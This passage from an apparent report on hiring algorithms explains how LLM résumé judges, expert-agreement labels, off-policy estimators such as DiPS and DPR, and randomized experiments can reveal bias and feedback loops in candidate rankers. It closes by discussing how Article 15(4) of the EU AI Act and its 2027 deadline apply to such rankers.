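Grading people one at a time has its own errors. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé and asked the models to check for them, the models' detection rates ranged from 26% to 87%. After the same change, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 but still recommended every version of the résumé for the shortlist. The cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions also varied, from 53 to 73 out of 100, so a platform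 that changed its judge without adjusting the cut-off could suddenly exclude many people whose CVs hadn't changed.

The audit found no significant average difference in scores between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes and other surnames, but individual scores sometimes differed sharply. After the researchers removed two qualifications from one résumé, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other cases favoured the surname from the disadvantaged group. Unlike a consistent penalty for newcomers, errors that vary in direction partly cancel out across a large training set.

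A consistent error also affects more people when one judge grades everyone. If some recruiters underrate bookkeepers returning from long career breaks, others may still contact them, but if the judge's policy requires recent experience, these bookkeepers get low grades for every job. Because the policy is written down, though, the platform can find the rule, change it and grade everyone again. As long as grades don't depend on past exposure or outcomes, retraining on them won't by itself make the penalty grow.

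### Agreement among experts as a label

An older approach uses the judgements already in a platform's records. De-Arteaga and her co-authors had proposed in 2018 that experts' decisions could serve as labels where the experts almost never select anyone. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, extended this idea to cases where experts consistently say yes, and added a check that the agreement involves more than one or two people. Applied to recruiting, the method works as follows:

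1. Train a model to predict whether a recruiter will contact a candidate.
2. Find candidates for whom the model is at least 95% sure of the decision.
3. Calculate how much each prediction would change if one recruiter's past decisions counted slightly more. Keep only those predictions that don't depend heavily on a few recruiters.
4. Label the remaining candidates with the predicted group's actual decisions, and use observed outcomes for everyone else.

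The third step matters because usually only one recruiter has made a decision about each candidate. If a single recruiter handles nearly all the bookkeeping jobs and never contacts people with career breaks, the model may predict very confidently that such candidates won't be contacted, even though it has only learned that recruiter's habit.

Jobindex recruiters contact only about a fifth of the people they view, so most of the consistent outreach decisions would be decisions not to contact someone. Like the 2018 version, the method would label the uncontacted shop managers 0. It wouldn't automatically penalize group B, whose 10% contact rate is above the 5% limit. But it would penalize group C, whose contact rate is only 1% even though 30% of its members would respond positively.

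De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method with hospital records and 20 simulated experts who decided which emergency patients needed priority. The observed outcome was hospitalization, which missed some patients who needed urgent attention. The table gives each model's AUC for identifying all patients who needed priority.

| Simulated experts | Outcomes only | Decisions only | Combined labels |
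|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on some patients, poor on others | 0.796 | 0.425–0.547 | 0.858–0.860 |
| Half reject every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All reject 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of women and rejects them all | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
| All reject every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The combined labels helped even when a model trained only on experts' decisions did worse than chance, because the method used only the decisions on which experts agreed. The method also worked when only some experts shared a bias, or when the bias led them to reject most women but not all. But when every expert rejected every woman, the method treated their agreement as expertise and the model learned the bias.

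These simulations assumed that outcomes were available for everyone, and separate versions covered selective labels. On real calls to a child maltreatment hotline, the method significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that the usual outcome, placement outside the home, didn't capture. Agreement among recruiters may be less reliable than agreement among hotline workers, because a contact target or a shared search engine can lead many recruiters to overlook the same people without judging them.

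De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model selects each group before and after adding the experts' labels. In a simulation where all experts rejected every woman, the gap in selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points to women's disadvantage, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other simulations with biased experts. A very large shift is therefore a warning, but a smaller one is hard to interpret because the groups may really differ.

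Relevance grades could be another check. If recruiters almost never contact a group and a language model also grades its members as unsuitable, the platform has somewhat more reason to label them 0. If the model grades them highly, people could review a sample of their CVs and message some of the candidates. Agreement between the model and recruiters would still be weak evidence where the model may have learned the same prejudice, such as a belief that long career breaks make people worse bookkeepers.

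## Testing a ranker when the records favour the old one

Suppose engineers have built a ranker that places accounts assistants higher for bookkeeping jobs. They will probably test it on old records before any recruiter sees it. The easiest test is *offline replay*, in which they re-sort the candidates from past searches with the new ranker and count how many of those now near the top responded positively at the time.

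In this example, a recruiter saw six candidates and contacted the first three:

| Candidate | Old place | New place | What happened | Would respond positively if contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2 | Contacted, accepted | Yes |
| Bo | 2 | 5 | Contacted, declined | No |
| Carl | 3 | 4 | Contacted, accepted | Yes |
| Dorte | 4 | 1 | Not contacted | Yes |
| Emil | 5 | 6 | Not contacted | No |
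| Freja | 6 | 3 | Not contacted | Yes |

Two of the old ranker's top three candidates accepted, so it scores 67%. The new ranker's top three are Dorte, Anna and Freja, but only Anna's acceptance is in the records, so it scores 33%. All three would have accepted if the recruiter had contacted them. Promoting someone nobody contacted can lower a ranker's replay score but can never raise it.

The same thing happens in the running example, where both groups are equally interested. A list of people from group A scores 6% in replay, and a list with equal numbers from both groups scores 4.5%.

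If engineers left the uncontacted people out of the test, the new ranker would look better than the old one because it puts Anna and Carl above Bo. But the test would ignore Dorte and Freja, whose promotion is the main difference between the two rankers. Testing on shuffled results, as LinkedIn did in 2018, gives Freja a fair chance of being seen, but she still counts as a failure if the recruiter skips her.

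*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that a higher score on a company's private logs doesn't prove that hiring has improved. By the same reasoning, the new ranker could score lower than the old one in replay without being worse.

### Estimating what the new ranker would have achieved

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records collected under one ranker to estimate how another would have performed. A policy here is a rule that gives each candidate a probability of being shown. Hayashi, Goda and Saito (2025) adapted the method in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets* to platforms where a match requires the company to contact the candidate and the candidate to respond positively.

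Suppose each search shows one candidate. The old ranker shows a bookkeeper in 80% of searches and an accounts assistant in 20%, while the new one would show them in 40% and 60%. Recruiters contact 20% of the bookkeepers and 10% of the accounts assistants they see, and 30% of those contacted respond positively. The new ranker's match rate would be

40% × 20% × 30% + 60% × 10% × 30% = 4.2%

The platform has to estimate this from the old ranker's records. In 1,000 searches, it would expect 48 matches with bookkeepers and 6 with accounts assistants. Inverse propensity weighting can correct for whom the ranker showed, much as it corrected for whom recruiters contacted. Each record gets the weight

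w = probability that the new ranker shows the candidate / probability that the old ranker did

which is 0.5 for bookkeepers and 3 for accounts assistants. The estimate is (0.5 × 48 + 3 × 6) / 1,000, or 4.2%. It's correct on average but depends heavily on the six matches with accounts assistants. Each additional one would raise it by 0.3 percentage points.

Hayashi and colleagues' two estimators, DiPS and DPR, reduce this variation by using contacts, which are more common than matches. With C for contact and Y for a positive response, as before, C × Y is 1 for a match. Let r(x) be a model's prediction of the response rate after contact, g(x) its prediction of the match rate, and G the average of g(x) over the candidates the new ranker would show. Each estimator averages one of these expressions over the logged searches:

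| Estimator | Expression to average | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | w × C × Y | 4.2% | 0.80 points |
| Doubly robust | w × [C × Y − g(x)] + G | 4.2% | 0.80 points |
| DiPS | w × C × r(x) | 4.2% | 0.42 points |
| DPR | w × [C × r(x) − g(x)] + G | 4.2% | 0.42 points |

DiPS counts each contact as 0.3 of a match, whatever the candidate replied. The estimate for accounts assistants then uses 20 contacts instead of 6 matches, which nearly halves the standard error. Like the doubly robust estimator, DPR also subtracts the predicted match rate and adds it back for the candidates the new ranker would show. This hardly helps here, but it can help more when the weights vary widely.

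The standard errors in the table assume that r(x) and g(x) are correct and fixed. If engineers estimated the accounts assistants' response rate only from the 20 contacts in these records, DiPS would use the same six matches again and would not improve the estimate. The improvement comes from what the response model learns from other candidates, which can also make its predictions wrong. If the model puts the accounts assistants' response rate at 20% instead of 30%, DiPS gives 3.6%. DPR has the same bias, even if its weights and predicted match rates are correct.

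### What the estimators assume

All the weighted estimators need *common support*, meaning that the old ranker had some chance of showing everyone the new one would show. If 30% of the new ranker's recommendations are people the old one never showed, inverse propensity weighting and DiPS leave out their matches, as offline replay does. DPR and the doubly robust estimator use the model's predictions for these people, but those predictions are based on data about other kinds of people. Engineers can at least calculate how much of the new ranker's list is affected. Hayashi and colleagues show how to use weights for similar candidates instead of individuals, which makes common support easier to meet.

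Another assumption is that recruiters treat each candidate the same way regardless of who else is on the list. This may not hold at Jobindex, where recruiters have a contact target. If half the bookkeepers disappear from the list, recruiters may contact more of the accounts assistants to meet it. The calculation also leaves out what happens when many companies contact the same person.

Hidden information is less of a problem here than in the earlier estimates of interest. A match requires a contact, so the platform needs the response rate only among people recruiters would contact. If recruiters contact only the accounts assistants who are ready to move, 40% may respond positively, and that is the right rate for predicting matches as long as recruiters keep choosing candidates the same way.

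But the number of matches may be the wrong target. In the example, the old ranker's match rate is 5.4%, higher than the new one's, so a platform would reject the new ranker even if its off-policy estimate were perfect. The estimate would correctly predict fewer matches, because recruiters contact accounts assistants half as often, but it wouldn't show whether recruiters are right to do so.

### Results on simulated and real records

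Hayashi and colleagues first tested their estimators on simulated companies and job seekers. DiPS and DPR had lower mean squared errors than the standard methods in most of the tests, and were better at identifying which of two rankers would produce more matches. They had slightly more bias than the standard weighted estimators but much less variance. Their advantage over those estimators was clearest when there were many job seekers to choose from.

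The simulated old ranker made common support easy to achieve. It showed a candidate who was certain to match about 61% as often as one who was certain not to, so every candidate had a reasonable chance of being shown. A real ranker that puts the same few people at the top of every list would leave many more candidates with little or no chance.

The second test used records from live experiments on Wantedly Visit, the Japanese platform mentioned earlier. Only 1.2% of the records were matches, so a sample of 8,000 records contained about 96 matches. The test compared estimates made from the old ranker's records with the new ranker's actual results. DPR had a much lower mean squared error than the standard methods at most sample sizes.

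DPR chose the better ranker less reliably than DiPS and inverse propensity weighting did, although its estimates were more accurate. Inverse propensity weighting overestimated the new ranker's match rate, which led to the right choice because the new ranker was better. On another platform, the same error could just as easily favour a worse ranker.

The researchers also had to estimate the probability with which each ranker had shown each candidate, because they couldn't reproduce the exact values. They seem to have underestimated the old ranker's probabilities, which made the weights too large. Their model also underestimated response rates. These two errors partly cancelled out in DiPS, but they may not elsewhere. A platform could avoid the first error by recording the probabilities when it shows the candidates.

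### What live experiments add and miss

In a live experiment, a platform randomly assigns recruiters to the old or new ranker and compares the results. Dorte and Freja can then appear at the top of a real list, so the platform sees whether recruiters contact them and how they reply instead of having to guess.

The usual measure of success counts only candidates whom recruiters contacted. A ranker can therefore raise it by showing people who are easier to recruit, which may explain part of the gain in the 2017 test by Ramanath and colleagues. Suppose recruiters see 1,000 people, contact 200 and get 60 positive responses. A new ranker could raise the total to 75 by showing people whom recruiters contact more often (250 contacts, 30% positive responses) or people who respond positively more often (200 contacts, 37.5% positive responses). Reporting the contact and response rates separately would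 distinguish these cases, but neither rate shows whether the candidates were better suited to the job. The platform needs another measure for that, such as whether employers keep candidates under consideration after reviewing them.

Feedback loops are harder to detect because both groups of recruiters may contribute to one shared training set. In the running example, suppose half the recruiters use a ranker that allocates impressions according to the last round's positive responses, and the other half use a corrected ranker that shows groups A and B equally. The table shows what happens to the uncorrected ranker:

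| Round | Group A's share, separate training data | Group A's share, shared training data | Positive responses per 1,000 impressions, separate training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 45 |
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 50 |
| 3 | 80% | 74% | 54 |
| 4 | 89% | 76% | 57 |
| 11 | 99.9% | 78% | 60 |

Group B almost disappears when the two rankers train on separate data, but when they share data, group A's share levels off at 78% because the corrected ranker keeps supplying responses from group B. Engineers might conclude that the loop is mild and give everyone the uncorrected ranker. Without the corrected ranker's data, group A's share would start rising again.

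A test that ends before the first retraining has a similar problem, because the two rankers look identical until then. Running the test for longer isn't enough if engineers judge it by positive responses. The corrected ranker gets 45 positive responses per 1,000 impressions in every round, while the uncorrected one rises from 45 to 60 as it shows fewer people from group B, so a longer test makes the uncorrected ranker look better.

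### An experiment that could detect a feedback loop

A platform could design an experiment to measure the loop itself:

1. Divide the market into occupations and regions, and randomly assign each part to one of two versions of the ranker. Assigning whole markets keeps most candidates from receiving messages because of both versions.
2. Start both versions from the same model, then retrain each only on records from its own markets.
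3. In both versions, fill a few places on every list with people chosen at random from those who meet the job's basic requirements. Keep the number of places and the requirements fixed throughout, and don't base the requirements on the model's scores.
4. After each retraining, record each group's share of impressions, its contact rate and its positive response rate, separately for the ranked and random places.

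The random places provide a comparison that the ranker can't directly influence. Engineers should leave the records from these places out of training during the experiment, because training on them would add exploration and weaken the feedback loop. Afterwards, the records would help with off-policy evaluation of future rankers, because every eligible candidate had a known chance of being shown.

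The measurements could help distinguish several explanations for a change in group B's position:

| Change over several retrainings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Group B gets fewer ranked places, but its contact and response rates in the random places stay the same | The ranker is amplifying an existing difference |
| Recruiters contact fewer people from group B in the random places | Recruiters' preferences have changed, perhaps because of the lists they see |
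| Fewer contacted people from group B respond positively in the random places | Candidates' interest has changed, or recruiters are choosing or writing to them differently |
| The same change occurs with both versions | The labour market or the database has changed, or both versions have the same loop |

Jobindex's recruiters used the recommended list for about 1,370 jobs a month during Kaya and Bogers's study. Filling two places on each list at random would give about 1,370 random impressions a month for each version. If recruiters contacted these candidates at the usual rate, Jobindex could measure the contact rate for each of two equal-sized groups to within about 3 percentage points each month. Positive responses are rarer, so Jobindex would need a year to measure the response rate to within 2 points. Recruiters would probably contact fewer of the random candidates than usual, which would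 make both estimates less precise.

The number of retrainings matters more than the number of weeks. A platform that retrains its ranker every night could complete ten rounds in ten days, but many replies would arrive too late to influence those rounds.

Such an experiment gives each version only half the data, which may make both less accurate. The platform may also have to let one version push a group off the list. It could limit the harm by deciding in advance to stop the experiment if a group's share of impressions falls below a certain level.

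### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will soon give recruiting platforms in the European Union a legal reason to look for these loops. It applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of these systems must eliminate or minimize the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" and take appropriate measures against any loops that remain. The article doesn't specify a test or an acceptable level of bias.

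Recruitment and selection tools are one of the Act's high-risk categories. In draft guidelines, the European Commission includes tools that rank candidates for recruiters and tools that find candidates on professional sites or in an agency's own CV database. That description fits the rankers at LinkedIn, Jobindex and Randstad. Leaving the final decision to a recruiter doesn't by itself change the classification, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in its *Employment Spotlight*. The draft excludes tools that candidates use on their own initiative to find suitable jobs.

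It's less clear whether periodic retraining counts as continuing to learn. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) takes the narrow view that Article 15(4) covers only online learning, in which a model updates itself during use. Other models may still fall under Article 15(1), which requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives some support to the narrow view, since it describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". But the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* uses a hiring system retrained on its own output as an example of an Article 15 feedback loop.

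The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a biased ranking can affect later training data whether the model updates every minute or every month. The narrow reading might cover LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, because it adjusts its recommendations after each recruiter's actions, but not a ranker that engineers retrain every month.

Under the AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats periodic retraining on recent job applications as an ambiguous case, because the model's performance may shift between demographic groups even when the kind of data stays the same. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate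 Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, argue that hiring rules are written as if systems stay the same between audits and leave unclear whether small updates require another audit.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if its developer planned and assessed them in advance. Article 15(4), which sets out the duty to address feedback loops, describes the systems it covers in almost the same words. A company that relied on the exception for its monthly retraining would therefore find it hard to argue that the duty didn't apply.

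The EU AI Act could also affect live experiments. It generally exempts research and testing before a system's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that it's unclear how this applies to experiments that send some users to an updated model. Article 60 allows real-world testing of high-risk systems under certain conditions.

None of these duties applies to recruitment tools yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set 2 December 2027 as the date they start to apply to high-risk systems in the category that includes recruitment. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

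Systems already in use before December 2027 are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date. A platform could argue that retraining an old ranker on new records does not change its design. If that argument held, the feedback loop could continue without the duty ever applying. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include rankers at public employment services, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.
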